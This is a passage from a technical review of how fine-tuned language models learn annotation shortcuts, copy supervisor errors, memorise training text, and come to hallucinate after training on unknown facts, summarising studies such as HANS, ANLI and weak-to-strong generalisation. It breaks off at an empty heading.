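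A cue lowers the loss only to the extent that it improves the predictions the model could make without it. Suppose that, in the 85% example, the model can also predict 95% of the labels correctly from its understanding of the task alone, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the cue. Its loss is then about 0.199 nats without the cue and 0.142 with it. The cue therefore lowers the loss by only 0.056 nats, about a fifth of the reduction in the original example. When the cue and the model's understanding of the task point to different labels, the model still gives 77% probability to the label based on the task and 23% to the one based on the cue. If the model understood the task perfectly and all the labels were right, the cue would not lower the loss at all.

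The argument therefore depends mainly on what is easier to learn, and that varies by model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues divided test examples into an easy set, in which every pattern in the hypothesis pointed to the right label, and a hard set, in which every pattern pointed to a wrong one. InferSent, an older model without large-scale pretraining, scored 97.2% on the easy SNLI examples and 58.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a pretrained model, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. On MNLI, the gap was 38 points for InferSent and 15 for RoBERTa. The hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, but that applies to both models, and RoBERTa, which had learned more about language before fine-tuning, lost much less accuracy on them.

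However, models can learn simple biases very quickly. Burns and colleagues took correct labels for several language tasks and flipped the labels on the longest prompts. Models learned this error much faster than they learned the errors of a smaller language model whose labels were equally accurate overall.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the argument on shortcuts based on sentence structure. They suspected that NLI models treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. A model using this lexical overlap heuristic would wrongly label "The actor paid the judge" as entailed by "The actor was paid by the judge". They also studied two narrower versions. The subsequence heuristic treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed, so a model would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor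 danced". The constituent heuristic does the same for any complete grammatical unit in the premise, so a model would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Adopting these rules helps a model predict MNLI's labels. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that supported the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule worked 89% of the time. The two narrower rules worked about 95% of the time. The exceptions to the lexical overlap rule were weak evidence against it, because 133 of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second shortcut and keep the first.

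Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 examples generated from templates. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four almost always recognised real entailments. The table shows the models' scores on the HANS examples where the heuristics fail. Guessing would score 50% on these examples.

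| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT (pretrained) | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the same heuristics as the models.

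BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, although earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. It could probably tell them apart, but training on MNLI did too little to make it use that ability. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the failure mostly to the training data. The architecture also mattered, since SPINN did better than ESIM on the two narrower heuristics after training on the same examples.

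The NLI classifiers tested in HANS date from 2016 to 2018 and are all tiny by current standards. Their results are strong evidence that a model can have high in-distribution accuracy while relying almost entirely on a shortcut. They do not show that current language models rely on the same shortcut, and RoBERTa's results on the hard examples in *HypoNLI* suggest that better pretraining reduces the problem.

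### When a student corrects its supervisor

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues measured how far a capable model copies the errors of a weaker labeller. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels for a task, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

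$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the larger model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so its PGR would be zero.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were weakest on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Students thus corrected label errors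 least in the comparisons that RLHF depends on, although Burns and colleagues did not train a chat model with these reward models.

The students must have copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. This fits the result about the lowest loss, since further training brings the model closer to the labels, including the wrong ones. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's error and also concludes that the student should not be trained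 too much on weak labels.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models when data is limited. They tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding the supervisor's guess to every prompt, in a sentence saying that the writer thought the answer was correct or incorrect. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

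Human habits may be closer to this easy case. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than those of a small model. Proebsting and Poliak found that language models given SNLI's instructions produced many of the same artifacts as its crowd workers, which suggests that human errors are already easy to imitate. Weak-to-strong results may therefore overstate how well a capable model would correct human annotation bias.

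*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, likewise argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from, since a slightly less accurate one could be better if its errors look random to the student.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the case where a cue causes the errors. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows, usually pictured in pastures, from camels, usually pictured in deserts. A minority of pictures break this pattern. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always does better than its teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the pictures the teacher labels for the student. If the shares differ, the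 student may do no better than the teacher however many labels it receives, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. The proofs cover a form of linear regression, but experiments with real classifiers showed the same trend.

Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm on some tasks, and when the prompt contained the supervisor's guess, the PGR was only about 0.05. The method relies on the student's own predictions being better than the labels. If pretraining has given the student the same bias as the labellers, greater confidence would strengthen that bias.

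### Changing the training data

If a shortcut works because the data supports it, a developer can change the data, most simply by removing the examples that contain cues. Liu, Zheng and colleagues did this for SNLI with different thresholds for what counted as a cue. After mild filtering, which kept 67% of the data, the NLI model ESIM improved from 68.2% to 70.9% on the hard examples, while its score on the full test set fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. With the strictest filter, which kept only 4% of the data, the gap between easy and hard examples shrank from 29.4 points to 7.7, but this was because the model became worse at both. Its accuracy on the hard examples fell to 53.8%.

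Adding counterexamples avoids this loss of data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. They also tried leaving some types of sentence out of the additions, with mixed results. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects without having trained on that type. But when the additions included passive sentences only as counterexamples, BERT got every real entailment from a passive sentence wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

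This approach also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid that by having annotators look for a model's weaknesses. Each annotator received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and then saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the annotator tried again, up to five or ten attempts. If it was wrong, other people checked whether the annotator's label was correct. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data for annotators to try to fool in the next round. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 163,000 training examples, including unchecked ones that did not fool the model. Its test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and were checked.

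The table compares RoBERTa trained on three existing datasets with RoBERTa trained on those three plus ANLI. The last four rows are stress tests, each targeting one weakness.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| SNLI | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Hard part of SNLI | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
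| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The ANLI score rose from chance level, with almost no change on SNLI. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the older data with the same amount of ANLI, the score on the first round still rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, so the gain did not come just from more data. Numerical reasoning also improved a great deal, and workers in the first two rounds had often used numbers and dates to fool the model. But accuracy on negation and word overlap, which correspond to two of the best-known shortcuts, hardly changed. Adversarial collection seems to have fixed mainly the weaknesses that the workers exploited.

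The procedure did not remove artifacts either. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypotheses scored 50%, 46% and 43% on the three rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. On the last two rounds, the full model scored less than three points higher. Its score fell by four points on examples from annotators whose work was absent from training, which Nie and colleagues consider negligible. They also note that the procedure suits classification and ranking, but that it is less clear how to apply it to text generation. This limits its use for the demonstrations that teach a chat model.

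### Changing the loss

A developer can also keep the data and give some examples more weight in the loss. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) weights each example by $1/P(y \mid h)$, where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone. For the 85% cue, 85 of every 100 examples with the cue would get a weight of $1/0.85$ and the other 15 a weight of $1/0.15$. Each group then has a total weight of 100, so the cue no longer predicts the label.

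In practice the probabilities are estimates, and small errors in them can change the weights a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore smoothed the weights, which leaves some of the bias in place. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on JOCI, a dataset in which researchers paired sentences automatically before people labelled them. With moderate smoothing, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI but fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MNLI. On SICK, another dataset of automatically paired sentences, accuracy rose by only half a point. Some of the fall on MNLI is to be expected, because its test set contains the same artifacts as its training set, so a model that stops using them becomes less accurate on that test set.

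Product-of-experts debiasing uses a second model to account for the cue during training. The developer first trains a bias model that sees only the part of the input that should not be enough, such as the hypothesis. The main model then learns through the product of the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; b(y \mid h)$$

Here $b$ is the bias model, which stays fixed, and the loss applies to $\hat p$. In the example with the 85% cue, the bias model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. If the main model ignores the cue and gives both 0.5, the product is still 0.85 and 0.15, which matches the data, so learning the cue would not lower the loss. After training, the developer uses the main model alone. If the bias model captures real knowledge as well as artifacts, the main model becomes less likely to learn that knowledge too.

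In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reports a small gain from a method called product-of-experts training. The experiment used ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, on SNLI. Accuracy was 89.3% with ordinary training and 89.1% with debiasing, and the share of predictions that agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 examples with negation and overlapping words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

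Mathew's method reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. It gives less weight to examples on which the bias model is confident, whether or not the bias model is right. All 100 examples with the cue would receive the same lower weight, and 85 of them would still have the same label. The same model would therefore still have the lowest expected loss, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds with limited data. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' weights depend on the label and are higher for the exceptions.

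The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. A perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. If the correct figure is 45.8%, the debiased model agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would. If it is 57.7%, even the model with ordinary training agreed less often than a perfect model would, so the further fall would not clearly show less bias.

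## Memorisation, overfitting and learned bias are different failures

A fine-tuned model can do badly on unfamiliar inputs without memorising or overfitting, although people often blame one or the other. A model that treats the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction may be unable to recite any training example, and may still have been improving on held-out data when training stopped. These failures also need different remedies. For example, stopping training early limits overfitting but does little about a bias the model learned near the start.

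### Three definitions and three tests

Memorisation means that a model has stored specific training examples and can reproduce them nearly word for word. The usual test gives the model the start of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) counts a passage as memorised if the model produces it exactly when given the $k$ tokens before it and always choosing the most probable next token. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

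Overfitting means that further training improves the fit to the training set while performance on unseen examples gets worse. Developers detect it by computing the loss on held-out examples from the same source after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Overfitting has begun when the training loss keeps falling but the held-out loss starts to rise. *FictionalQA* (2025) ran this test and the memorisation test on invented documents that no model could have seen before. The held-out loss fell and then rose. The strongest models eventually reproduced the last 50 tokens of every training document, but the models almost never reproduced the endings of held-out documents.

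A model has a learned bias when it has picked up an annotation bias from its labels. This can be checked by testing the model on data that other people produced or that follows a different rule. Geva and colleagues tested models on examples from annotators whose work was excluded from training. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models, dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The reward models therefore depended little on which labellers supplied the comparisons, but a habit common to all five groups would raise both figures and leave the difference unchanged.

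### Bias without the other two

A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each word appears with each label and ignores word order, so it cannot store a sentence. Proebsting and Poliak trained one on SNLI's hypotheses, and it still learned annotation artifacts well enough to predict the labels of most hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote.

Held-out loss does not reveal a learned bias if the same people wrote the training and held-out examples, because learning their habits lowers the loss on both.

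### Worse loss and better answers

Held-out loss can also get worse while a model's answers improve. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for InstructGPT for 16 epochs, and the models overfitted on held-out loss after the first. More epochs still raised the models' reward scores and human preference ratings, though the paper doesn't say by how much where it reports this. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT model by its reward score on held-out prompts rather than its loss.

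The two measures can diverge because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the labeller's exact answer, while raters judge the answers the model writes. Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the labellers always wrote the good one.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the good answer is more probable | 70% | 80% |
| Probability of the more probable answer | 0.70 | 0.99 |
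| Held-out loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.929 |
| Good answers when sampling from the model | 58% | 79% |

The later model gives good answers more often, but its loss is higher because it is very confident on the 20% of prompts it gets wrong. Whether it has overfitted depends on which measure the developer uses.

Rising held-out loss can still be a warning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that, as with InstructGPT, performance kept improving over repeated epochs of SFT while held-out loss rose. However, models with a higher loss gained less from the RLVR that followed. Overfitting also harmed InstructGPT's reward model. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted within one epoch. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once prevented this and made the reward model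 much more accurate on held-out data.

### How much text SFT stores

Slack and Al Moubayed measured word-for-word memorisation in eight models during SFT on up to 5,000 examples per dataset for up to eight epochs. They gave each model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. In their main comparison, the rate ranged from 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B to 25.7% for Llama 3 70B, and larger models generally memorised more. Rates were highest on instruction-following data, where the largest model reached 29.7%. Of the data types tested, this is the closest to the demonstrations used to train chat models.

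Much of this memorisation occurred in the first few epochs, often before the held-out loss reached its minimum. A developer who stops at that minimum may therefore avoid overfitting and still have a model that can reproduce training examples verbatim. Slack and Al Moubayed also tried stopping once the partial overlap between the model's output and the training text passed a threshold. This reduced memorisation to 8.3% on average, but left task performance 7.8 points below its best.

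A model can reproduce training text exactly without having memorised it. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who has typed `range(10`. Any competent model will add the closing bracket, whether or not it has seen that line before. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends also testing similar text from outside the training set. In one such comparison, capable models reproduced training text and outside text at essentially the same rate, because they were copying text already in the prompt. Slack and Al Moubayed's measure has no such control, so their rates may include passages that the models could have guessed.

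### The same data in SFT and in RLHF

Pappu and colleagues used a control model to compare memorisation across the stages of RLHF. They used 6,554 synthetic Python programs and ran most of their experiments on Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They excluded passages that were very short or closely resembled the prompt. They counted a passage as memorised if the model's version was within 10% of the original, by edit distance relative to length, and the control model's version was not. They also inserted invented file paths containing people's names into some of the programs, each about 15 times.

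| Use of the data | Ordinary code memorised | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model, followed by RL | 0.9% | 0% |

The score the policy receives for each answer carries very little information about any particular text in the reward model's training data. The policy also memorised less than 0.5% of the prompts used in the RL stage after 70 epochs. But models can memorise preference data when they train on it directly. When Pappu and colleagues trained Gemma models on the same code with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that has no separate reward model, the models memorised 18.2% to 19.5% of it.

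RLHF is less effective at removing what a model has memorised during SFT. Of 319 passages that a model had memorised in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorised after RL. (The abstract says a majority remained, but in this experiment it was slightly under half.) The fine-tuned model reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of completions. RL with a weak KL penalty reduced this rate to 12.6%, but RL with a strong penalty left it unchanged.

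The RLHF model memorised little but still learned a bias. With a weak KL penalty, one policy answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour comments, because 40% to 50% of the lines in the ordinary code it was trained on were comments, and all of that code had a positive label. The policy could learn this preference from the reward model's scores without memorising any of the programs. Their results are good evidence that RLHF models memorise less training text than SFT models, but they do not show that RLHF models reproduce fewer of the labellers' habits.

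### Stored text that does not appear

A model can also fail the prefix test and still have the text in its weights. In *Memorization* (2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced much of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced almost none of it. After further fine-tuning on 500 or more examples, the extraction rate for that book rose to about 90%, close to the pretrained model's, but the rates for four other books did not recover in this way.

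Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found that models trained with RLVR on harmless facts disclosed more of the personal information they had memorised earlier. On one measure, DeepSeek-V3.1's recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370. None of this information was in the RL data, so the training had made stored text easier to retrieve.

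Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that a model trained with RLVR on mathematics also reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them because RLVR's objective rewards correct answers and does not directly make the questions more probable.

They also argue that comparing strings undercounts memorised data at least tenfold. In one of their examples, a model trained with SFT wrote a multiple-choice question with the same calculation as a training question but mostly different options. A common string measure gave the pair a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while their measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.986. This looser definition of "memorisation" includes lightly altered copies, but it may also include a new question that the model wrote after learning the general pattern of such questions.

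### What a model gets right before it memorises

A model can memorise its training answers and still solve new problems. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Several of the fine-tuned models had almost perfect accuracy on the training problems, but their accuracy on test problems varied widely.

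A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many valid solutions, so a model can answer correctly without copying the recorded solution. Kang and colleagues treated a problem as memorised once the model's perplexity on the recorded solution fell below a threshold $p$. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. This criterion is somewhat looser than the prefix test, because the model does not have to write the solution out.

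Their main measure is the pre-memorisation accuracy of a training problem after epoch $m$:

$$\text{PreMemAcc}_m = \min\Big\{\max_{m' \le m}\big(\text{Acc}_{m'} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Perp}_{m'} > p]\big),\; \text{Acc}_m\Big\}$$

$\text{Acc}_m$ is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right after epoch $m$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ sets the accuracy to zero once the model has memorised the solution. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts after one epoch, 80% after two, and 100% after three, when it has also memorised the solution. Its pre-memorisation accuracy is 80%. A model that went straight from 10% to reciting the solution would score 10%, although both models end at 100% accuracy.

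The average of this measure over the training problems closely matched test accuracy and explained between 88% and 97% of its variation across training runs. Final training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold $p$ to make the prediction as good as possible, which inflates the result, but a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on others.

They then made the models begin their solutions with "First" or "We know that", phrases that did not begin the recorded solutions. Accuracy on the training problems had been nearly perfect but now fell well below that, especially on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. The models had apparently learned little about these problems beyond the recorded text, whereas for the others they had learned a working method as well. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so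 this experiment could not reveal a bias that the two sets shared.

### Failure to transfer and forgetting

A low score on an unfamiliar test after SFT can mean that a new skill did not transfer to it, or that training damaged an old skill. Telling which happened requires a score from before training as well. If a model scores 40% both before and after SFT, what it learned did not transfer. If its score falls from 40% to 10%, it has lost some of an earlier skill.

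Comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning often mix up these failures, because reinforcement learning usually starts from the SFT model. If reinforcement learning raises the 10% in this example to 30%, it will look like the method that generalises, even though the model did better before either kind of training.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found much the same pattern. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance peaked partway through SFT, then fell by the end. Reinforcement learning restored part of the loss, but only when it started from versions of the model saved between steps 420 and 1,200. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same rise and fall, but in-distribution accuracy kept rising until the end of SFT, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the forgetting. Both papers used tasks with checkable answers, so their results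 do not show that RLHF would restore lost skills.

SFT can even reduce a model's performance on the kind of problem it was trained on. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on problems and solutions from the MATH dataset. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 30.6% to 23.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for Mistral 7B.

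### What "SFT memorises" means

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) makes the best-known claim in this area. It defines memorisation as the capacity to generate "near-exact copies of training examples", which agrees with the strict definition. But its main evidence is that accuracy falls when a rule changes, for example when a card game counts jacks, queens and kings as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. A model that had learned a shortcut, that face cards are always worth 10, could fail this test without being able to reproduce any training example. Forgetting also plays a part, since accuracy under the changed rule in a navigation task fell from 80.8% before SFT to 1.3% after it.

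Other papers also use "memorise" loosely. Peng and colleagues write that SFT makes models memorise surface correlations, and that the fault lies in what models memorise rather than in memorisation itself. In one of their examples, models tend to apply Pythagoras's theorem when the words "right angle" appear, even if the triangle has no right angle. This is another shortcut that a model can learn without storing any particular problem. SFT can also succeed on new problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that SFT generalises to new problems when its data covers their solution methods well.

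In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) stated a new rule in the prompt and scored the answers by both the new rule and the old one. A Llama model trained on a card game with face cards worth 10 had a success rate of 0% when the prompt made them worth 5. By the old rule, its success rate was 68%, close to the 71% it achieved on the original game, so it could still play but ignored the instruction. Models also kept using the old names for the directions in a puzzle about pushing boxes. This explanation does not fit every case, because a Qwen model in the card game scored 23% by the new rule and only 1% by the old one.

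Early in SFT, the models mostly followed the new instructions in the prompt. As training went on, they stopped doing so and instead applied a fixed rule they had learned.

The model may still have memorised answers in the card game, though. Four cards from 13 ranks make only $\binom{16}{4} = 1{,}820$ different hands, ignoring suits and order, and the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations, so it had probably seen most of the test hands during training. Testing it under the original rule with hands it had not seen would show whether it had learned to solve them or had memorised the answers.

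## What written answers teach a chat model besides the task

A classification label is often a single word, but a chat model trains on whole written answers. The answers also have a length, a tone and a degree of confidence, and they state facts that may not have appeared in the pretraining data. SFT trains the model on all of this along with the right answer, and the model can learn traits that a person reading the answers would not notice.

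### Style without substance

In early 2023 several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, much of which users had posted online.

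In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitation models did worse than ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
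| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Style transferred much better than facts. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one case the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same structure as ChatGPT, an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. Imitating style also had a benefit, since the models took on ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text.

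The lower scores after broad imitation may overstate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, and a model that has learned to chat may put a correct answer inside a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational data conflicts with the benchmarks. Even if that explains the lower scores, 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output added little knowledge, and the crowd workers didn't notice that.

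Later work showed that imitation can transfer more than style. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions from its reasoning model R1 that had reached the right answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after large-scale reinforcement learning. This is partly consistent with the 2023 results, since Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation worked when the data targeted one skill, and that a better base model helped more than extra data. Unlike the answer to a factual question, a worked solution also shows a method that applies to other problems.

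### Correct answers that teach guessing

Gudibande and colleagues also warned that training a weaker model to imitate a better one might teach it to guess. They took this argument from others, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a 2023 talk reported by the technology site The Decoder, Schulman used the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", whose answer is *Solo*. Fine-tuning on this question and answer teaches a model to report the fact if it learned it in pretraining, but to guess a film title if it didn't.

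Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail. It applies to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not to tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt. Labellers cannot tell which facts a model has learned, so they will write some answers that it doesn't know. The model can memorise such an answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it can learn a more general behaviour, producing a plausible answer whether or not it has the knowledge. According to this argument, labels that are all correct can therefore cause hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact.

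The same mismatch arises when the answers come from another model. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns to state facts outside its own knowledge. It may also learn to answer "I don't know" to questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

Goldberg concludes that training for truthful answers requires reinforcement learning, because invented answers are usually wrong and will earn low scores. How well this works depends on the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering, so answering pays only if

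$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right if $c = 4$, and should always guess if $c = 0$. An RLVR checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else matches the $c = 0$ case, so it also rewards guessing. Since a model may never say "I don't know" on its own, Goldberg suggests teaching it the phrase with SFT first.

The case for RLHF is weaker than the case for reinforcement learning with accurate scores. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model gave little indication of how much better or more correct one answer was than another. Labellers may also lack the information to check a claim and so reward what sounds right. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a reward model's hallucinations can seriously undermine reinforcement learning for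 factual accuracy.

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after RLHF. That result comes from tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Goldberg's argument does not cover such tasks, so the result neither supports nor refutes it.

### Testing the argument on known and unknown facts

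Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and Google's PaLM 2-S as the base model. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts and recorded the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt, or 170 answers per question. A fact counted as highly known if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, and as maybe known if it was right for only some. It counted as weakly known if only sampled answers were right, and as unknown if no answer was.

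They then trained the model on the same number of examples from each category. The table shows its accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and after 50 epochs, when it had learned every training example.

| Training examples | All test questions: best stop | All test questions: 50 epochs | Highly known questions: best stop | Highly known questions: 50 epochs |
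|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. Maybe-known examples, rather than the most familiar ones, gave the highest overall accuracy, apparently because they taught the model to recall facts it had learned less firmly.

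The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point it had fitted most of the known examples in a mixed dataset but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the data made almost no difference. The damage came later, as the model fitted them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

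where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has fitted, each as a share of the dataset. If half of the data is unknown, fitting that half costs about 4 points. In such a dataset, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Early stopping thus avoids most of the harm.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It gave fewer right answers than the model trained on the original data (about 36% of all questions instead of 43%), but also fewer wrong ones (22% instead of 57%).

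### Guessing or forgetting

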